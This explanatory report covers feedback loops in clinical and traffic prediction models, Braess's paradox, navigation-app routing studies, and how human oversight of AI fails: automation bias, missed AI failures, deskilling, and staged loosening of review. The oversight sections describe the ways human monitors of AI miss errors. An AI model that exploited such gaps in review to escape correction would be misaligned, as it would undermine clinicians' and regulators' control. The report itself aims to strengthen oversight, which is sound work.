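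The proofs cover a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Neither the proofs nor the simulations measure how often real patients are harmed. But doctors do use predictions this way. For example, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

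The danger is greatest when a hospital uses a model to ration or withhold something that works. When doctors instead give an effective treatment to the patients at highest risk, the model's accuracy usually falls because patients do better, as in the blood pressure example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain poor results such as the AUC of 0.63 for Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan. It could explain that result only if staff had acted on the scores often enough to prevent many cases.

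### Retraining on patients the model has affected

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on data from recent patients. This works well when the model can't influence the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 and found that retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The visits were already over, so the predictions couldn't have affected their outcomes.

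Retraining a model after doctors have acted on its predictions can reinforce a mistake. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, the hospital doesn't offer such patients ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves enough in the meantime to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

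Retraining can also undo a model's benefits. In the blood pressure example, suppose staff treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model predicts 40% for the high-risk group, so staff treat them and the rate falls to 20%. A second model, trained on those results, predicts 20%, so staff stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. A third model would lead staff to resume treatment, and a fourth would lead them to stop again. Sending pneumonia patients with asthma home because intensive care had kept earlier patients like them alive is the same mistake.

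*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows with a constructed example that this kind of updating can also make the better of two models look worse. A developer who compares the old and new versions on recent patients may then choose the worse one.

### Ways to break the loop in hospitals

The most direct remedy is to test how using the model affects patients, rather than how accurate it is. A hospital group can randomly choose which wards or doctors see the predictions first, then compare how patients fare, as the Saudi sepsis trial did. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would find 90 survivors per 200 patients where doctors followed the model and 110 where they didn't, so the harm would be clear without interpreting the AUC. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the treatment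 may be out of date.

Later versions need data that the model hasn't affected. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes keeping a group of patients for whom doctors don't see the score, and retraining only on them. Developers can't use patients who had a score but received no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. But patients in the holdout group miss any benefit from the score. If a hospital has 2,000 high-risk patients a year and holds out 10% of them, then in the blood pressure example 40 more people would have a dangerous fall in blood pressure each year. Staggering the launch reduces this harm, since wards can serve as the holdout group until they get the model.

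Hospitals should also record which treatments each patient had and when they started. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, explain why this matters for QRISK3, a score that British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins. It predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years, but its developers didn't account for some patients starting statins during that time. A patient's score may be low because similar people later took statins, so a low score doesn't mean that the patient would be safe without them.

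Adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve the problem. van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the risk to 11%. She shouldn't stop taking her medication, because the difference probably arises from a history of high blood pressure that the model doesn't include. That history led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raises the risk of disease.

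What doctors need is a prediction for each treatment they are considering. Suppose a hospital has these records of an illness:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 24 of 80 die | 1 of 20 dies |
| Untreated | 10 of 20 die | 8 of 80 die |

Treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. It looks harmful when severe and mild cases are combined, because 25% of treated patients die and only 18% of untreated ones. With dozens of relevant factors, each category has too few patients to compare directly, so analysts use statistical methods such as giving extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them.

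These methods fail if the records leave out something important, as they would here if nobody had noted severity. They also need patients who went without the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, all of which included only patients who received it. The stated main aim of eleven of the studies was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Data from randomised trials avoid hidden differences, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital treats.

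### Braess's paradox

Drivers who act on a traffic forecast can make it wrong within minutes. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tested this with AI agents that repeatedly chose between two roads. When plain traffic figures replaced an advisory that included a warning, 96–100% of the agents picked the road that had been almost empty. The average trip took 94–100 minutes in that round and later settled at 67–74. People responded to the same warning differently from the agents, so these results are weak evidence of how real drivers would behave.

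A road can also get worse for everyone without any mistake in the forecast. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can lengthen every trip. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes:

- Start to A takes (number of cars)/100 minutes, then A to End takes 45 minutes.
- Start to B takes 45 minutes, then B to End takes (number of cars)/100 minutes.

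The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more cars it would be slower and some would switch. Each trip then takes

2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link and on to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, the road from Start to A takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes from Start to B. The same holds for the second half of the trip. Everyone therefore uses both congestible roads, and each trip takes

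4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

A single driver can't save time by going back to an old route, which would take 85 minutes according to HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*. The link adds 15 minutes to each of the 4,000 drivers' trips, or 1,000 hours in total.

The link slows everyone down only when there are more than 3,000 drivers. With 2,000 drivers, it would shorten trips from 55 minutes to 40.

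Even with 4,000 drivers, the link could be slightly useful if someone limited its use. The average trip is shortest, at 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the link and the rest divide evenly between the old routes. But those 500 would take 45 minutes while the other 3,500 would take 67.5, so the 3,500 would have a reason to switch.

Showing thousands of commuters a back street that only residents used to know, as a navigation app can, has an effect similar to building a road. Real cases of the paradox are hard to confirm. In Seoul, for example, traffic sped up after the city removed a major expressway, but the city also reorganised its buses during those years.

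### What simulations of navigation apps found

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from the GPS records of private cars and requested routes from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They then ran the simulation with different shares of drivers following the recommended routes, from none to all. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random variation to represent imperfect knowledge.

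As more drivers followed navigation apps in heavy traffic, they used fewer roads, and more of the emissions came from main roads, which make up about 6% of the network.

| | Fall in number of road segments used, at full adoption | Main roads' share of CO₂ with no app users | Main roads' share with only app users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

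The effect on total emissions differed between cities. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut carbon dioxide by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Florence, the benefit was largest at 70–80% adoption and then shrank. In Rome, the best level of adoption was between 20% and 70%, depending on the service. As adoption rose further, four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no app users, by as much as 9.1% for Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps in Rome sent cars to main roads that were already full, while those in Florence and Milan used roads with spare capacity. TomTom's eco-routing, which is designed to save fuel on each trip, showed much the same pattern as the other services.

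These results probably overstate how much real apps concentrate traffic, because the researchers requested routes for future dates and so got advice based on typical conditions. A live app would detect the resulting jam and send later drivers elsewhere. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, concludes that routing with live information has spread congestion across the network. Both findings can be true because they use different comparisons. Apps spread out drivers who would all have stayed on the motorway, but bunch together drivers who would each have picked a slightly different route.

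Other simulations suggest that apps help, mostly when roads are busy. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which Google's routing cut travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide by 1.7%. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) tested a bypass that was 6% longer than the direct road. Sending cars along it made no measurable difference in light traffic, but it reduced the total travel time of all vehicles in heavy traffic, when queues had lengthened the direct trip from 161 seconds to 339.

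Rerouting can sometimes improve the air for residents. In *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026), a simulation of the Swiss village of Schattdorf, it lowered nitrogen dioxide around homes. Rerouting more than 5% of vehicles every six minutes brought no further reduction. The result comes from a single run for a village with several parallel streets, and a village with only one main road would have little to gain.

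### Measurements on real roads

The evidence that navigation apps send heavy traffic onto local streets comes largely from residents. In 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, decided to close its streets to outside drivers because some people couldn't get out of their driveways (Rojc, 2018, *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets*). Los Angeles residents made similar complaints about Waze, which had about 2 million users in the area (Los Angeles Times, 2015, *California Commute*). Waze replied that it varies its routes and had seen no data showing unusually heavy use of any one residential street.

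The effect of the apps is hard to separate from general traffic growth. Cut-through traffic is much older than the apps, and a spokesman for the Los Angeles transport department told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that he couldn't attribute its increase to any single cause. Residents who blame an app for the traffic on their own street may well be right, but a city needs traffic counts from before and after the app came into use to know how much of the increase it caused.

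The best measurement so far comes from a six-month Google experiment in ten US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The researchers chose about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. On alternate days, Google Maps steered drivers away from these stretches if another route on similar roads took about as long. On the other days, it gave its normal advice. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation.

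| | Median change |
|---|---|
| Speed on the congested stretches | about +2% |
| Fuel use on those stretches | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected roads | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected roads at peak times | +0.5% |

The second pair of results matters more for total delay because it includes the roads that received the diverted cars. On a 30-minute trip, a speed gain of 0.35% saves about six seconds. According to SFGate's report in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), speeds on the congested stretches rose more in some cities, by about 4.6% in places like Los Angeles where the researchers targeted motorways.

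Because the advice was switched between days, this is strong evidence that the new advice caused the improvement. The experiment also shows that Google's normal advice was sending slightly too many cars through the bottlenecks. But it compares two kinds of app routing, so it doesn't show whether a city's traffic would be better or worse without apps.

The two estimates of emissions savings differ, but both are tiny for cities with millions of cars. Arora and Kreidieh estimate potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 metric tons a year, equal to the emissions of around 200 vehicles.

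### Spreading drivers, sharing data and charging for roads

Google's experiment suggests that an app can spread drivers out without giving many of them a much slower trip. Çolak, Lima and González reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*. In their model of city traffic, central routing saved a lot of time even when it gave only moderate weight to the common good. Reaching the lowest possible average travel time is harder. In the Braess example, an app would have to give 500 drivers a 45-minute trip and everyone else a 67.5-minute one. Drivers could take turns, each getting the fast route one day in eight, but anyone with a rival app could ignore the rota.

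Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the Google study, told SFGate that if rerouting works too well, more people will start driving and cancel the gains. An experiment that switches rerouting on and off from day to day would probably miss this, since people don't start commuting by car because of one faster day. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers, which matters because a city may have its own reasons for keeping traffic off the alternative roads.

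Waze shares data with the Los Angeles transport department. This can help engineers find cut-through routes, but sharing data doesn't by itself divert traffic. France went further in August 2022 with a decree meant to stop navigation apps from encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* questions whether the decree has changed the routes that apps recommend.

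Road pricing works on drivers whichever app they use. In the Braess example, a toll on the link worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time would hold its use at 500 cars, because the 45-minute trip with the toll would then be no better for drivers than the 67.5-minute trip without it. For someone who values an hour at $20, the toll would be $7.50. Closing the link would work almost as well in the rush hour, when trips would take 65 minutes, compared with an average of 64.7 with the toll. But the city can drop a toll when traffic is light and the link saves everyone time.

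Stockholm tested a simpler version in 2006, charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre for about seven months. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, rose again when the trial ended, and fell again after the charge became permanent in 2007. This is good evidence that the charge itself reduced traffic. But such a charge does little for residential streets outside the centre, where a city would still need turn restrictions, speed bumps or an agreement with the app companies.

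## Keeping human oversight effective

Hospitals and traffic authorities often rely on a person to notice when software is wrong. A radiologist can overrule a risk score, and a traffic engineer can reject a proposed signal timing. AHRQ warns that this approach assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Someone who approves whatever appears on the screen adds cost and delay without much safety.

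### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why human oversight is so hard, long before hospitals used AI. The paper is about people who run industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. What remains is mostly watching the machine and handling rare, difficult situations. The operator is less practiced at handling those situations because the machine now does the routine work that used to provide the practice.

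If a doctor reads 2,000 electrocardiograms a year and software takes over the 1,960 easy ones, the doctor still has to read the 40 difficult ones but gets 98% less practice.

Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings the output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Such skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would never have that experience.

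Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the system. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A traffic controller whose signals have run automatically all day has no time to do this if the software fails during a motorway closure.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as some of Hutchins's sailors did with bearings. Bainbridge also calls the human monitor's job "an impossible task", because an organisation installs software to make certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to judge whether those decisions are acceptable.

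If this argument applies to medicine, we would expect doctors to often miss an AI's mistakes and to lose some of their own skill as they use it. The evidence for missed mistakes is much stronger than the evidence for declining skill.

### An AI that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a reliable AI starts to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. In fact, the advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

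Half of the participants saw the advice before they listened. The others had to listen and answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Making people record their own judgment before they see the machine's is called cognitive forcing, and is meant to keep them thinking for themselves.

Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI's answer was always wrong in the last block, so participants agreed with bad advice 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

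Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right 52% of the time, about chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Yet their initial answers were about as accurate as at the start, so many must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Their confidence in their own answers had fallen sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

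The last block is the hardest to interpret. In it, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, which may simply have confused people. A real AI is also unlikely to be wrong every time, and a doctor on a ward could examine the patient. But participants were already less accurate with the AI than without it in the second and third blocks, before the mismatched pictures appeared.

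It isn't surprising that so few people noticed the decline. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of recordings and makes mistakes independently of the AI. When the AI is 90% reliable, the share of cases on which they disagree is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%

When the AI is 60% reliable, disagreements occur in 44% of cases. In a block of ten cases, that means four or five disagreements instead of the two or three expected with a 90% reliable AI, but even the 90% reliable AI would produce four or more in about a quarter of blocks. Across 1,000 cases from a whole department, disagreements would rise from about 260 to 440, an increase too large to be due to chance.

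The AI's decline is therefore a pattern that emerges only across many cases, and few doctors see enough cases to spot it. Cognitive forcing may still be worthwhile because, if doctors record their own answers before seeing the AI's, the hospital can count the disagreements.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues studied this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

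| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these mammograms wrong. Correct suggestions account for part of each gap, so the table doesn't show how far incorrect ones lowered the radiologists' accuracy below its unaided level. The size of the effect in a clinic is also hard to predict. Real software makes far fewer mistakes, so it has fewer chances to mislead radiologists, but they may also be less suspicious of the mistakes it does make.

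A missing warning can also mislead clinicians. The same review describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result is consistent with the suggestion in the German screening data that radiologists look less carefully at mammograms tagged as normal.

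Training doctors to question AI may help keep their oversight effective. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the cases.

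Doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points.

The worse performance of doctors given wrong AI advice may show only that bad information leads to bad diagnoses. A misprinted textbook or a mislabelled blood sample would also make a doctor do worse, without any automation bias. The study had no group without AI, so some of the difference could come from good advice helping the other doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

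The objection is a good one, since the trial can't show that doctors defer to machines in particular. But a hospital that counts on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes has a problem even if they defer to people just as much. The objection applies less to the heart-sound experiment, because half of its participants recorded their own answers first and then abandoned many correct ones. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors would believe a colleague just as readily, warning them about machines will achieve less than giving them another source to check.

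### Do doctors lose their skills?

Researchers have looked for loss of skill most closely in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. On days without it, the same doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

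The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

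With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced, though chance could explain the difference. This is another reason for caution, because doctors who had only become dependent on the software should have done at least as well with it as they had before. A general decline, either in the doctors' attention or in the number of adenomas to find, fits the figures at least as well as dependence does. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

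van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably does one part. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

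A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

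| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. This doesn't directly contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish study could have picked up a temporary lapse in attention that had passed in Norway. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

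*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving on examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate, and suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That deserves a proper test, but the study did not assign patients at random, and doctors seldom overlook half of all invasive cancers. A difference between the patients therefore seems more likely.

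Beginners could be at greater risk because they may never learn to work alone, though the little evidence so far suggests otherwise. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors' later performance and found that those who had trained with AI did better. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

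So Bainbridge's prediction about lost skills is still unproven in medicine. Her worry was closer to the case of a doctor who has used AI for ten years, which none of these studies covers.

### What oversight has to achieve

A person can take part in every decision without overseeing any of them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes involvement that shapes an output from oversight that corrects it. A doctor who must sign each prescription before software can issue it helps to produce every prescription. A doctor who can step in to stop or change prescriptions that the software issues by default has a corrective role. Baum and Laux compare the required signature to a gate and the power to step in to a switch.

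Requiring a doctor's signature does little for safety if the doctor signs without reading. According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risk. They argue that the European Union's AI Act sets this higher standard by requiring effective oversight of high-risk systems. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, a test that, as worded, depends only on whether a person took part.

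The person who uses an AI system is often also expected to oversee it. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI, for example, helps to produce the result and is also supposed to notice if the AI is failing. Baum and Laux recommend adding someone more independent who reviews overall patterns, such as a programme manager who compares recall rates between clinics.

Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible tests of success. Either the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should never do worse than the person alone. Complementarity requires the pair to pass both tests.

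| | AI working normally | AI failing |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 50% |
| Doctor alone | 85% | 85% |
| Doctor with AI | 93% | 65% |

A doctor using the AI does slightly worse than the AI alone when it works. When it fails, the doctor does better than the AI but far worse than they would have done without it. The heart-sound experiment showed the same pattern.

If this AI fails for one week in 50, the doctor with AI is right 92.4% of the time over the year, compared with 85% for the unaided doctor. That yearly average doesn't show how accurate the doctor was during the failure. A hospital that wants the doctor to add accuracy should compare the doctor and AI together with the AI alone. If it wants protection against a breakdown, it should compare them with an unaided doctor on cases where the AI is wrong. Real failures may produce too few of those cases, so the hospital may have to create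 some.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues propose much the same for colonoscopy, with scheduled periods when the AI is off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

Doctors find fewer adenomas when AI is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic switched it off for 100 of its 1,000 yearly colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. Radiologists can practise without affecting patient care by reading old images whose answers are known, and traffic controllers can practise on a simulator.

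Measuring a doctor's unaided skill takes more cases than most doctors will provide. A clinic needs about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Norwegian doctors typically did about 100 per phase. A department or a group of hospitals could detect such a decline, but one doctor's figures would mostly reflect luck.

None of these studies tested how much practice is enough. A modest amount is still sensible where the AI could fail suddenly and the doctor would have to continue without it. Practice matters less for tasks that can wait until the software is working again.

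### Planted errors

A hospital can plant mistakes to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

Suppose reviewers correct 45 real mistakes in a month and catch 12 of 20 planted ones, or 60%. If the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones, the software made about

45 / 0.60 = 75

real mistakes, and the reviewers missed 30. With only 20 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the number missed could be anywhere from 11 to 68. That is imprecise, but the hospital would otherwise know only about the 45.

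Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would then stop trusting it. One study Bainbridge cites found that a system performed worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. If software is wrong in 1% of cases and a hospital plants errors in another 1%, half the mistakes staff see are planted.

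Hospitals that plant errors to test staff should probably plant few, tell staff about the practice, and reveal each error before anyone can act on it. Testing staff on old cases is safer, but people who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual. Traffic authorities should not plant errors in live signals.

### Showing when the AI may be wrong

Reviewers could divide their effort better if they knew which outputs were doubtful. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, displaying an AI's confidence had no significant average benefit, but a newer trial is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant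 errors.

Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for the advice on each case. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light also gave doctors new information, like a second opinion on the advice. It probably helped more than the benchmark figure, since a high general accuracy may have made people doubt themselves in the heart-sound experiment. However, the trial tested the two cues only together, so their separate effects are unknown.

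Other models may spot an error that a researcher has planted fairly easily. They could be much worse at spotting ChatGPT's own errors, because models trained on similar text may have learned the same mistake. The light would then be green, giving the doctor even more reason to believe the mistake. A hospital should therefore test such a display on the AI's own errors before relying on it.

### Checking a sample thoroughly

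A reviewer with ten hours a week can spend 36 seconds on each of 1,000 outputs or ten minutes on each of 60. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one mistake, and ten minutes is long enough to work out the answer independently.

But nobody checks the other 940 before they take effect. Sampling protects later patients by exposing faults in the system, but it does little for a patient whose case falls outside the sample, so it suits decisions whose mistakes are mild or easy to reverse. At least part of the sample should be random, because a reviewer who picks only odd-looking cases will miss mistakes that look normal.

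### Loosening review in stages

A regulator can also move from full review to sampling in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, and reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample.

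For the first 100 patients, the physician is what Baum and Laux call a gate, able to correct a prescription before the AI issues it. From the 101st patient, the physician can correct a prescription only after it has been issued, and once only a sample is reviewed, the physician may never see many of the mistakes.

An AI that makes no mistakes on 100 patients could plausibly still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. If it makes a mistake with probability p, independently for each patient, the chance of no mistakes in 100 patients is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%.

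| Patients without an error | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if the reviewer catches only half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last column matters because the experiments above give good reason to doubt that a physician who sees the AI's choice first will catch every mistake. The state could estimate how often physicians catch mistakes by planting a few errors, or by having a second physician prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice.

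Another problem is that rare dangers may not show up in early cases. If one patient in 200 has a condition that makes a usual treatment unsafe, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. The developer could test the AI on invented patients with such conditions instead of waiting for real ones.

The number of patients alone is a poor reason to loosen review. Five errors among the first 100 patients should delay the next stage, and the state should decide in advance how many errors would cause a delay and what would restore full review.

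The physician then has to rely on the weekly sample to detect any later deterioration. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20, and a software update raises the error rate to 5%. The first week's sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one mistake. After two weeks the chance would be 87%, but by then about 40 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be tolerable for skin creams from a short approved list. For drugs that can cause serious harm within days, a physician should keep approving each prescription well beyond the 100th patient.

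## Monitoring the system and preparing for breakdowns

Drift is a change in patients, traffic, equipment or practice that makes a model less accurate, even if nobody updates the model. A laboratory may replace a machine, a hospital may open a cancer ward, or a new bypass may send lorries down a road that used to have few. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds changes in how staff code diagnoses and in other software that supplies the model's data.

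Drift is sometimes mild. In the replay of emergency department records, regular retraining improved accuracy only slightly. But a pandemic or a broken data feed can ruin a model within days, so a hospital needs both measurements that react quickly and slower, more conclusive ones.

### What to measure

Inputs are the easiest part of the system to monitor. Creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, is reported in two common units, and the figure in micromoles per litre is about 88 times the figure in milligrams per decilitre. If a laboratory switches from milligrams to micromoles without telling anyone, every patient will appear to have kidney failure. Software can catch this by comparing each day's averages, and the share of missing values, with those in the data used to build the model. A traffic authority can similarly check for loop detectors that report no cars at 8 am on a Monday.

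The alert rate is also available immediately. If a hospital normally has 50 alerts a day and they occur independently, the daily count typically varies by about √50, or 7, by chance. A day with 75 alerts is 25 above normal, about 3.5 times the typical variation, and is worth investigating. A flu outbreak could cause the same rise without any fault in the model.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual cases, needs checking for each group of patients as well as overall, because errors in different groups can cancel out:

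| | Patients | Predicted cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established clinics | 900 | 90 | 80 |
| New clinic | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

A model can look perfect overall but predict only half the cases at a new clinic. Suppose it predicts 10 cases among the clinic's 100 patients and 20 occur. Chance would typically move the count by about √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3, so the ten extra cases are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Similarly, a forecast of travel times can be right on average across a city but five minutes too low on the one road with building works. Before attributing errors to drift, a hospital should also check whether treatment prompted by the alerts has prevented some cases.

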